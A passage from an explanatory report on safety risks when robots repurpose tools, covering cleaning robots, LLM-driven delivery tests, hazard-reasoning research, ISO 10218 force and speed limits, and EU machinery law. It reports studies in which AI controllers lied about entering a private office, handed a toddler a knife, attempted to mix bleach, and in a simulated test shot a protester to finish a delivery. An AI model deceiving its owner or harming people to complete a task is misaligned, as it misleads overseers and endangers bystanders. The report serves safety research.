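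Harm from repurposing generally begins when a robot uses a part for a job that nobody assessed. The new use makes an assumption behind one of the safeguards false (here, that the motor rests between movements), and no sensor or person detects the problem in time. Somebody or something also has to be in the way, so most new uses do no damage.

In the earlier example, 1,000 robots tried 250 unplanned uses a day. Suppose 2% of those uses break an assumption, monitoring misses half of these, and a person is in the way in one case in a hundred. These invented rates give 2.5 undetected hazards a day and about nine injuries a year. If the rates are independent, halving any of them halves the injuries, so an owner who cannot predict new uses can still reduce the harm by noticing more of them.

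### What a risk assessment takes for granted

Engineers choose safeguards for the uses they know about, and often don't write down what those uses have in common, such as the shape of the contact. If a padded forearm presses on someone with 40 newtons over 20 square centimetres, the pressure is 2 newtons per square centimetre. The plastic rim of a brush might touch only half a square centimetre, and the same force then produces 80 newtons per square centimetre. A force sensor in the wrist gives the same reading both times, which is why contact limits for robots that work beside people cover pressure as well as force.

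A new use can also change the load on a part. A floor brush may meet 5 newtons of drag in normal use, but pushing a 10-kilogram box with it takes about 39 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.4, which could snap the brush's mount. A 20-kilogram robot carrying 10 kilograms also needs 50% more distance for an emergency stop than it does when empty, given the same braking force.

A tool extends the robot's reach. An arm 0.8 metres long that picks up a 1.2-metre mop can sweep a circle with a radius of 2 metres, over six times the floor area it covers without the mop. At the same joint speed, the far end of the mop moves 2.5 times as fast as the gripper. If a scanner slows the robot only when a person comes within 1.5 metres, the mop can hit someone before the robot slows down.

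Temperature is easy to overlook because it usually depends on what the robot touches. A suction inlet can pick up a glowing ember from a hearth as easily as a crumb, and the ember can ignite the dust in the filter.

Whether a part is clean depends on what it touched earlier. A gripper can safely hand someone a sandwich unless it has just pushed down the rubbish in a bin, and the contamination may not be visible on camera.

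Finally, a risk assessment is based on who is expected to be near the robot, which in a warehouse may be trained adults who are standing up. If the robot learns to open a door with its foot, it can end up in a corridor with visitors and a toddler whose face is level with the brush.

A new use can also defeat the sensors that would have caught the problem. A cleaning robot's front bumper can't detect a person if a box the robot is pushing hits them first. Asking the robot what it did is not a dependable substitute for sensors. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday scenarios. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this is not a real-world rate.

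### Cleaning units

Cleaning equipment shows these problems well because its job is to move material. A stiff brush can push a shoe, and a mop can drag a cable or carry whatever it has soaked up. A suction inlet can grip and carry a sheet of cardboard, but the cardboard blocks the airflow, which in many vacuum cleaners also cools the motor. A sprayer can wash crumbs off a shelf with a liquid meant for bathroom tiles.

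Cross-contamination happens when a tool carries germs or residue from a dirty surface to a clean one. Suppose a robot mops around a toilet and later uses the same pad to push plates across a table. If each contact leaves behind a tenth of what is on the pad, the nth plate receives

0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

of the original amount. The first plate gets 10% and the tenth still gets about 4%. The tenth is an invented figure and real transfer varies with moisture and material, but contamination fades slowly whenever each contact transfers only a little. Limiting the robot's force would not prevent it, because a light touch also transfers germs. A log of what each pad has touched since its last wash would be more useful.

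Spilled chemicals are more dangerous when they spread. If a brush smears 100 millilitres of solvent from a puddle 20 centimetres square over a square metre, the liquid has 25 times the surface area and at first evaporates about 25 times as fast, so vapour builds up in the air much sooner. The brush and wheels then carry the residue into the next room. If the spill is bleach and the next floor is wet with an ammonia-based cleaner, the two react and give off toxic chloramine gas.

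As with the toy in the brush's path, the robot may have smeared the liquid as a side effect of ordinary cleaning, or it may have used the brush as a squeegee to clear its way. The vapour is equally harmful in both cases, but the prevention differs. Better spill detection would prevent an accidental smear, but a robot that pushes the liquid aside has already detected it and must be given a reason to leave it alone.

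A robot can create a hazard with even less force by blocking an exit. A robot that has to clean under a stack of boxes might push them against a fire exit, gently and without touching anyone. Its floor coverage improves, and the boxes cause no trouble until people need the door. A robot could also park in a doorway to keep the door open while it mops. If the door is a self-closing fire door, smoke can then pass through the doorway.

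### Language models as delivery drivers

People also give robots new jobs. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could run a delivery robot in a home or office. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs. Their robot, a TurtleBot 4, looks like a robot vacuum and has a wheeled base from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, but the researchers do not mention a brush or suction.

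The language model received camera images and a map, and chose one command at a time, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or sending a message. According to its instructions, it had no arms but could carry things that people put on its tray. So people had chosen the delivery job, and the model decided only how to do it.

There were six tasks:

- find some packages near the exit
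- work out which package contained butter
- notice that the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at their desk
- wait until the person had taken the butter
- plan a route in stages of at most 4 metres
- complete a whole delivery within 15 minutes

Each model tried each task five times, for a total of 30 runs per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 40%, one run ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 37%, followed by GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. No model detected that the person had gone. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and docked six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter. Driving off early with butter is a nuisance, but it could cause a burn if the robot were carrying hot soup.

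The best evidence about hazards arose by accident, when models that had not yet been told the robot had wheels tried to drive it down stairs. That comes close to repurposing, since the models chose to drive on a surface that the wheels were not designed for. Once the models knew about the wheels, they began to avoid stairs, but they often mistook stairs for ramps. When a model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people, it misjudged the distance and the robot went over the edge. That fall was an ordinary driving accident. Sharrock and colleagues add that nobody could list every such physical limit for a more complex robot.

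The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and newer ones understand space much better. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* asks models to draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones 1. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most of its attempts in the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis. The 40% figure is therefore probably far too low for today's models on the navigation tasks, though neither result converts into a Butter-Bench score, and neither test measures whether a robot notices that someone is absent or waits for someone who is there.

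### Why positions and forces are not enough

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, September 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. A contextual hazard depends on the situation as well as the robot's state. Misalignment is robot behaviour that violates what people value, even though the user meant no harm. Examples include a robot that plans sensibly but crushes a bag of crisps while picking it up, and one that deceives its owner by sweeping rubbish under a rug. Adversarial actors misuse a robot's abilities or attack its software, sensors or communications.

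This taxonomy has no separate category for repurposing, and a case can fall under any of its headings. For example, smearing a solvent with a brush is a contextual hazard, and talking a robot into using its mop handle as a club falls under adversarial actors.

Sinha and colleagues further divide contextual hazards into physical and semantic ones. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of dangerous physical states, such as collisions or excessive forces. Semantic safety depends on what things are and mean. For example, a blanket is safe on a sofa but not on a space heater. A robot told to "clean the kitchen" should avoid mixing bleach and ammonia even if nobody has told it not to.

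No system can judge semantic safety from positions and forces alone. Suppose a system labels each situation safe or unsafe using only physical measurements, such as the position, speed and force of every part and object. In one case, a robot pours a bottle of water onto a floor still wet with ammonia. In another, it pours bleach onto the same wet floor from a bottle of the same shape and weight. The measurements are identical, so the system gives both cases the same label, and it is wrong about one of them. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) makes a similar point about a kettle, which a robot tilts in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

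Adding sensors sometimes helps. A chlorine detector could tell the bottles apart once they were open, and a good camera can distinguish a hand from a mug. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk, and that nobody can list every semantic rule in advance. Harm may also occur long after the action, as with the blocked exit. Sinha and colleagues treat physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum, because a semantic mistake still causes harm by physical means.

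*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts knowledge about hazards into regions of space for a robot to avoid. A vision-language model first checks whether a task could do irreversible harm and, if so, rejects it. Otherwise, it names pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the arrangements to avoid. For instance, it might rule out holding a full cup above a laptop. Software then marks the dangerous region in three dimensions, and the robot steers around it. This works only if the model has recognised the objects and the danger.

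Current robot policies often ignore such dangers. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained the VLA π0 only on safe demonstrations and ran it on a real arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for the baby. They tested each instruction 100 times.

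| Task | Safe version completed | Hazardous version completed |
|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% |
| Inserting an object into a slot or power socket | 33% | 25% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% |

In simulation, π0 completed 33% of hazardous tasks but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61%. Many of the "safe" outcomes therefore came from clumsiness, so the slightly lower figures for hazardous tasks are not evidence of caution. As training improved the model's skill on safe tasks, it also completed more hazardous ones. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut the average completion rate for hazardous tasks on the real arm to 0.4%.

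General-purpose models have the same weakness. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports tests in which arms running OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to mix bleach with other chemicals and to stab a baby doll, though the requests used no special tricks. Missing knowledge only partly explains this. The models Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested were nearly always safe when they gave text answers to questions about their scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling robots. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs.

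The tests by Chen and colleagues and those that Downing describes measure semantic safety rather than repurposing, because a person asked for the dangerous result and the gripper did its usual job. But a controller that fails to account for the meaning of a scene when following an order will probably also fail to do so when it selects a use for the gripper without being told.

A second model that monitors the first catches some of these mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested one that flagged every electrical and fire hazard, but only 73% of chemical hazards and 75% of food hazards, the two categories that matter most for a cleaning robot.

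### Improvisation that prevents harm

Forbidding every unassessed use would also do harm. People get hurt clearing jammed machines because they put their fingers near a mechanism that can suddenly restart. A robot that hooks the jammed piece out with its brush handle keeps their fingers away. The same kind of repurposing that smeared the solvent can also help contain a chemical spill, since a mop laid across the spill's path can stop it from reaching a drain.

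A robot has little time to look for an approved method when an object falls. A 2-kilogram pot that slips off a counter 0.9 metres high reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds and hits it with nearly 18 joules. If the pot starts to slide while a humanoid's hands are full, the robot might pin it against the counter with its hip. By the earlier estimate, a hip moving at half a metre per second carries about 5 joules, so the unplanned contact involves less energy than the fall. But if a child is standing between the hip and the counter, the robot should let the pot drop.

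A robot that improvises has to judge, in a fraction of a second, whether its action will prevent more harm than it causes. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) shows how badly this judgement can turn out, using a simulated test in which the models' only task was to deliver a package. In one scene, the robot came across a man beating up a worker. Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in two-thirds of its 30 runs, which some people might defend as protecting the victim. But when a protester stood in the way at the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of its 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Three other models never shot anyone.

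The models used the gun for its intended function, although shooting was not part of their task. The results are still evidence against a general exception for any action that a model expects to prevent harm. It seems safer to allow specific improvisations whose worst outcome is mild, such as hooking out a jammed piece when the power is off and nobody is close.

### The incident record

None of the experiments on repurposing, from the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows to Figure's dishwasher film, documents a repurposed part injuring a person or damaging property. The closest cases are the trips down the stairs in Butter-Bench, and Sharrock and colleagues mention no damage from those either.

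Other robot incidents had different causes. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) recall that a runaway robot dog almost rammed a team of people during a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Its legs were moving it around as designed, but nobody had control of them. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. The harm came from the robot's camera and from the pictures ending up on Facebook.

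The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that repurposing is safe. Researchers supervise their robots closely. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept an operator beside an emergency stop throughout their tests. Companies also choose which videos to publish, and few robots that can improvise have worked for long in ordinary homes.

Accident reports could also miss such cases. The entry "struck by robot arm" could describe a programmed arm that hit someone who had stepped into its path, or an arm that was using its elbow to push a door. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know which surface made contact, what uses the risk assessment covered for that part, and whether the controller selected the contact or made it by accident. The robot's motor log can help identify the surface, but determining whether the controller selected the contact may require running the policy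 again in the same scene with the door already open.

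## Force, speed and distance limits for robots that work beside people

A robot can share a space with people safely if it stops before anyone reaches it, or if any contact is too gentle to hurt. Both approaches need limits on distance, speed and force. For industrial robots, these come from the ISO 10218 standard, whose 2025 edition covers the robot itself in Part 1 and the finished installation in Part 2. The limits depend on the tool, the load and the part of the body the robot might touch, so they can all change when a robot repurposes one of its own components.

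### Only an application can be collaborative

ISO published Part 1 in 2006, then revised it and added Part 2 in 2011. The 2011 edition did not cover the robots that were starting to work next to people without fences (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). In 2016, ISO published a technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed.

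The 2025 edition absorbs most of that specification. The rules for separation distance are in a mandatory annex to Part 2, but the annexes with the contact limits and their tests are only guidance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) write in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the methods for calculating contact limits have not changed, so older calculations still apply. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the ISO working group, says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the specification will eventually become a standard of its own.

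ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", or cobot, because it treats the robot by itself as an incomplete machine. Manufacturers have long sold robots under that name, which suggests that the arm itself is safe, but only the whole application can be collaborative, including the end effector, workpieces and task program. ISO gives the examples of a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that in 2016 Nelson Shea asked whether an application would be acceptable if the robot were too weak to hurt anyone but was handling a knife.

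By this definition, a robot that puts down a sponge and picks up a knife has changed its application. When a robot runs a fixed program, a person makes that change and can repeat the risk assessment first, but a learned policy can make it in seconds without alerting anyone.

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household products, medical robots, uses with hygiene requirements or the hazards of robots that move around. The standard may therefore cover the arm movements of a humanoid in a factory but not the risk that it falls over, and it does not apply to a humanoid loading a dishwasher at home. Its limits are still a useful reference for home robots, because the physics of a collision is the same.

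### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), who worked from the final draft, list the conditions in *New standards for industrial robots*. A robot belongs to Class I if it meets all of these:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less
- its tool point cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second
- it cannot press with more than 50 newtons

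The conditions apply to the hardware's maximum capability, so a strong arm does not qualify if only software limits its speed. Robots that do not meet the conditions are Class II. The mass of a moving base also counts, which puts most mobile robots in Class II, including a 61-kilogram humanoid such as Figure 03.

Ferraro and colleagues explain that 50 newtons is less than the force at which pain begins on any body part that researchers have studied. The test spreads this force over at least 0.5 square centimetres, so the pressure is at most 100 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), which is also below the pain limits. But a Class I robot pressing with a knife edge that touches only 0.1 square centimetres can exert up to 500 N/cm².

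The class also determines how reliable the robot's safety functions must be. A safety function is a part of the control system that prevents harm, such as an emergency stop. Engineers rate its reliability from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. Class I robots need only PL b, which a single circuit without self-monitoring can achieve, while Class II robots normally need PL d. A Class II robot can comply by keeping the chance of a dangerous failure below 4.43 in 10 million per hour, or about one failure in 260 years of continuous running. When safety functions work in series, the weakest one limits the reliability of the whole chain. An integrator who adds a better-rated gripper to a Class I arm may therefore still get only PL b for a stop that depends on both.

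Nelson Shea writes that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. The new edition includes clauses on monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, and checking that a powered robot stays still. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027, and says every manufacturer still has requirements to meet by then.

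### Hand guiding and safe distances

The 2025 edition describes three methods for robots and people to share a space: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The 2016 specification had a fourth, in which the robot stops and stays still while a person is nearby. Ferraro and colleagues note that ISO no longer counts this as a collaborative method, although the stop remains available as a safety function.

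In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand while holding a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or clenches in panic. Class II robots always have this switch, but an integrator may have to add one to a Class I robot. Because the person sets the path, a learned policy has little room to use the arm in a new way.

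Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives sample values for a small UR5 arm. The person and the robot move towards each other, the person at 0.8 metres per second and the robot at 0.3. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 to stop. If it slows at a constant rate, the terms are as follows.

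| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 18.4 cm |
| v_r T_r | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 2.4 cm |
| S_s | how far the robot moves while braking | 2.3 cm |
| C | how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 8 cm |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 2 cm |
| Z_r | error in the robot's position | 2 cm |
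| S_p | total | about 35 cm |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot behaves the same way, the total rises to about 53 centimetres.

A controller can also start from the measured distance S and calculate how fast the robot may go, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). Solving the same condition for the robot's speed gives

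v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

where a is the robot's braking deceleration and C now includes all the position errors. With the UR5 values, the arm may move at 0.77 metres per second when the person is 70 centimetres away and at 0.3 when the person is 35 centimetres away. At 18 centimetres it must already be still.

Many installations use a simpler rule. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field outside it. The robot runs at normal speed while the warning field is clear, slows proportionally as a person crosses it, and stops when the person enters the protective field. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller with the distance rule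 built in, which predicts the smallest distance between robot and person during the whole stop and allows for the person speeding up.

### The speed of a safe collision

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps force and pressure below the level at which pain begins. The limits depend on how long the contact lasts. A robot slowly pressing a hand against a table is quasi-static contact. For transient contact, such as knocking the hand aside in less than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high.

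To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective masses of the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H, and the spring is the flesh, with stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the formula for the speed limit step by step.

1. When the robot hits the body part at speed v, the flesh compresses until both are moving at the same speed. The force is highest at that moment.
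2. By then the flesh has absorbed energy equal to ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). This combined mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two.
3. A spring compressed to a force F stores F²/2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO approximates a robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 12 kilograms by this formula.

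Suppose this arm might knock a person's hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and can take a brief force of 280 newtons. The specification's stiffness for hands is 75 newtons per millimetre, according to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide. The combined mass is 12 × 0.6 / 12.6, or 0.57 kilograms, and the highest safe speed is

v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 metres per second

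The hand can withstand a knock at that speed because it is light and moves out of the way, so it absorbs only about half a joule.

### How a new use breaks the calculation

The result of 1.35 metres per second assumes a blunt surface, a known load and a hand that is free to move. When a robot repurposes an actuator, any of these assumptions can become false even if the robot keeps to its programmed speed.

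The shape of the surface that presses on the person matters most. If the arm presses with 140 newtons through a pad of 4 square centimetres, the pressure is 35 N/cm². If it turns a dustpan on its side and presses with an edge of 0.1 square centimetres, the same force produces 1,400 N/cm². Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which causes sharp pain at over 1,000 N/cm², with a foam ball, which causes dull pain or none at under 50 N/cm².

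A smaller contact area also lowers the safe speed. If a cautious limit for a brief knock is 200 newtons per square centimetre, twice the highest pressure in the Class I test, an edge of 0.1 square centimetres must exert no more than 20 newtons, and the safe speed for the hand drops from 1.35 to about 0.1 metres per second.

A heavier load reduces the safe speed much more when the person's hand is trapped than when it is free. If the arm picks up another 10 kilograms, its effective mass rises from 12 to 22 kilograms, but the safe speed for a free hand only falls from 1.35 to 1.34 metres per second. The hand is so much lighter than the arm that extra robot mass makes little difference. A hand trapped against a table cannot move away, so the combined mass becomes the robot's full effective mass. With the lower force limit of 140 newtons for trapped contact, the safe speed is 0.15 metres per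 second before the arm picks up the load and 0.11 afterwards.

The robot may also reach a different part of the body. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports newer force limits and stiffness values from impact tests on volunteers. The table combines these with a hand mass of 0.6 kilograms and with the body masses from the specification that Zanella and colleagues quote. The robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms throughout.

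| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 250 N | 48 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.5 m/s |
| Forearm muscle | 170 N | 20.9 N/mm | 2 kg | 0.9 m/s |
| Thigh muscle | 220 N | 12.3 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.6 m/s |
| Middle of the shin | 270 N | 143.5 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.2 m/s |

The shin can take more force than the hand, but the safe speed for a robot that might hit it is about seven times lower. A standing person's leg cannot recoil, so ISO counts the whole body's weight, and the shin has little flesh to absorb the blow. An arm that engineers assessed for handing parts to people at bench height could therefore be far too fast if it learned to push boxes across the floor, where it might hit someone's shins.

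When Figure's humanoid bumps a drawer shut with its hip, several of these changes occur together. ISO's approximation counts half of the robot's 61 kilograms, or 30.5 kilograms, as the mass in the collision. If the drawer traps someone's fingers, the highest safe speed is about 0.09 metres per second, using the older hand values. At half a metre per second, the formula gives a peak force of about 750 newtons, more than five times the limit of 140. Padding on the hip would soften the blow but would not spread the pressure, because the edge of the drawer is what touches the fingers. The robot would start to tip at a steady push of 66 newtons, which is within the force limit, so this use of the hip would pass a check of steady force alone.

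Tools also affect the required separation distance. If the UR5 held the 1.2-metre mop described earlier, and the mop's far end again moved 2.5 times as fast as the gripper, the required distance would grow from 35 to about 42 centimetres. More importantly, the controller would have to measure this distance from the end of the mop. When the mop pointed at someone, that person would need to be 1.6 metres from the gripper, but a controller that accounted only for the gripper would let them come within 35 centimetres.

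Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on setting the robot's payload and its tool centre point, the reference position at the working end of the tool. A technician normally enters these when fitting a tool. If the robot picks up the mop on its own, both settings are wrong until someone or something updates them. A robot could update the payload itself, since Akbulut and colleagues' robot weighed each tool by the load on the robot's joints. The length and sharpest edge of an unfamiliar object are harder to measure.

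### Where the pain limits come from

Most of the pressure limits rest on one experiment. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers behind the project, describes the plunger as angular, so the experiment represents fairly sharp contact. Many of the force limits, which apply to blunt surfaces, came from a survey of older literature. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, accordingly divide the specification's values into those verified on volunteers and unverified ones.

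The experiment also did not include brief impacts. ISO set its limits for impacts by multiplying those for slow pressing by at least two, because people tolerate short loads better. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF tested impacts directly on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a slowly advancing plunger for pinching. For the back of the hand, Behrens and Zimmermann's impact limit of 250 newtons is close to the 280 in the worked example, and the two sets of values give similar speeds.

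They warn against adopting the new force limits without the new stiffness values. The old stiffness values came from the same literature survey as the old limits, and using them with the new limits could let a dangerous robot pass its test.

The new limits are the 75th percentile of the forces at which pain began, so about three-quarters of the people tested would already feel some pain at the limit. The usual defence is that pain begins well before injury. Zanella and colleagues consider pain limits cautious for this reason, and note that data on mild injuries are scarce because most injury research uses corpses, crash dummies and accident reconstructions.

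That defence is weaker for people unlike the volunteers, who were of working age. Nobody has tested these loads on a toddler's face. The Fraunhofer team considered impacts to the neck muscle too dangerous to test even on adults, so Behrens and Zimmermann estimated values for the neck muscle from those for the jaw muscle. According to the Fraunhofer slides, the 2016 specification does not allow any impact to the head or neck, so force limits are not enough for a robot that swings a broom at head height.

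Pain may also depend less on force than on how far an object pushes into the flesh. In a study for Panasonic that Behrens and Zimmermann describe, researchers pressed or struck volunteers with blocks of different sizes. The volunteers reached their pain limit at similar depths but at very different forces. This supports the hypothesis in DGUV (2019) that less force is needed to cause pain when the contact area is smaller. A single force limit for a robot that changes tools would therefore be too high for some tools or needlessly low for others.

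### Disputes about the model and the measurements

Engineers can also get different results from the same limits. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) shows that inconsistent terms in the specification permit several contact models. One assessor may assume that the body part is free to move and another that it is trapped. For the hand in the worked example, with the force limit kept at 280 newtons, the safe speed is 1.35 metres per second if the hand is free to move and 0.30 metres per second if it is trapped.

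Zanella and colleagues propose choosing the formula based on the robot's surroundings. Where a table or wall could trap the person, they use the trapped formula and the lower force limits, and elsewhere they allow for recoil. They criticise control researchers who assume the trapped case everywhere, because this slows robots unnecessarily. But their approach requires knowing where the robot will work and what is behind the person, and a robot that moves furniture can create a new place where someone could be trapped.

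They also criticise ISO's approximation of the robot's mass. The mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, just as a straight-armed punch lands harder than a flick of the wrist. ISO's estimate, half the moving mass, is often too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it is too low. A more exact formula exists, and a controller could also choose postures that make the arm feel lighter. But the formula needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, which is hard to keep up to date when the robot picks up unfamiliar tools.

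Measuring a real collision avoids some of these assumptions. The test device has a spring to represent flesh, a soft pad to represent skin, and a thin film to record pressure. Behrens and Zimmermann found that the pad has to be harder than skin, because the film wrinkles on softer material and records false pressure peaks. They conclude that such a device will always be an inaccurate substitute for a person.

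Most of the resulting errors make robots slower than necessary. For example, the softest spring and pad tested are together more than five times as stiff as the abdomen, so the device would overstate the force on it. But the device would understate the force on the shin, because even the stiffest combination, at 74 newtons per millimetre, is only about half as stiff. By the collision formula, the true force there would be about 40% higher than the reading. A passing test is therefore less reassuring for contacts low on the leg, such as those a robot's foot or floor brush could make, than for most others.

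The device also has trouble with sliding objects. A brush or mop drags across the skin as well as pressing on it, and the contact formula has no term for friction. ISO's draft report *Safety of machinery*, which covers machines in general, puts sliding contacts, impacts and slow pressing in separate groups.

Test laboratories follow ISO's principle that safety is a property of the application. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* offers tests of the robot, tool and workpiece together. An integrator can send in the gripper, the brush and the parts the robot will handle, but not every object the robot's policy may use after the test, such as a mop or saucepan lid.

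## Intended use and foreseeable misuse in standards and law

No laboratory can test every object a robot might pick up, so someone has to decide which uses to assess. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery, the maker begins by writing down what the machine is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, makes much the same procedure compulsory from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. Both assume that a person chooses how to use the machine.

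### From the stated use to the safeguards

The maker of an arm that scrubs floors with a brush would work through five steps:

1. Set the machine's limits. These include the intended use (scrubbing hard floors) and any reasonably foreseeable misuse (a child sits on the arm).
2. List the hazards that can arise within those limits, such as the brush trapping a finger against a wall.
3. Estimate each risk from how bad the injury could be and how likely it is.
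4. Decide which risks are too high.
5. Reduce those risks in a fixed order. The maker first tries to design the hazard out, for instance with a softer rim on the brush. Guards and sensors come next, and warnings to the user come last.

The maker then repeats the process, because a safeguard can introduce hazards of its own.

A hazard that arises only outside the limits never gets onto the list, so nobody estimates its risk. The maker fixes D, the set of designed functions, in step 1.

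The regulation defines intended use as use in accordance with the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse departs from the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, pressure to keep a machine running, and taking the "line of least resistance" in a task. A policy trained by trial and error also takes the line of least resistance, but the regulation's definition refers only to human behaviour.

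### When nobody misused the machine

Suppose a humanoid robot's instructions describe it putting dishes away with its hands. With both hands full, it shuts a drawer with its hip and crushes someone's finger. The owner asked it to put dishes away, as the instructions describe, so no person misused the robot. But the instructions don't mention pushing with a hip, so it is awkward to call the push intended use.

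The European Union's regulation is most naturally read as treating this as intended use, because the owner used the robot as instructed and the maker is responsible for how the robot carries out the job. Other clauses also support holding the maker responsible. Makers must design machinery to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and this clause is not limited to abnormal use by people. They must also ensure that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, although a policy that did what its training rewarded has not obviously made an error.

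There is also a broader argument that a maker who sells a robot on its ability to improvise has to foresee improvised uses. Buyers pay more for a robot that handles situations it wasn't programmed for, so unplanned uses are part of what the maker is selling. The regulation requires machinery to be safe under conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen", and a company can hardly call a behaviour unforeseeable after showing it in a film, as Figure did with the hip push. The maker is also best placed to look for new uses, since it can search the training data and run the policy in simulation.

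The objection is that step 2 requires makers to identify particular hazards, and they can expect surprises without knowing what those will be. For example, a hypothetical robot with 20 contact surfaces, 500 household objects and ten kinds of movement has 100,000 combinations. Testing each for ten minutes would take over eight working years, and retraining the policy could make the results out of date. The regulation applies its safety requirements only to hazards that exist under the conditions the maker foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations".

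A maker can avoid much of this work by assessing hazards instead of uses. For example, a robot can push a drawer shut in many ways, but there are only a few ways it could hurt someone's finger in doing so. A pressure limit on every surface of the robot therefore covers all the ways of pushing. Some of the regulation's requirements already address hazards regardless of use, such as the rule that a machine must not let a piece it is holding fall or be ejected, whatever that piece is.

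This answers the objection for crushing, cutting and burning, but not for hazards that depend on what the robot is handling. No general limit on force or speed would stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia. For those hazards, the maker can narrow the intended use, for instance by excluding cleaning chemicals, and build the robot to refuse to handle them. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible.

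### Self-evolving behaviour

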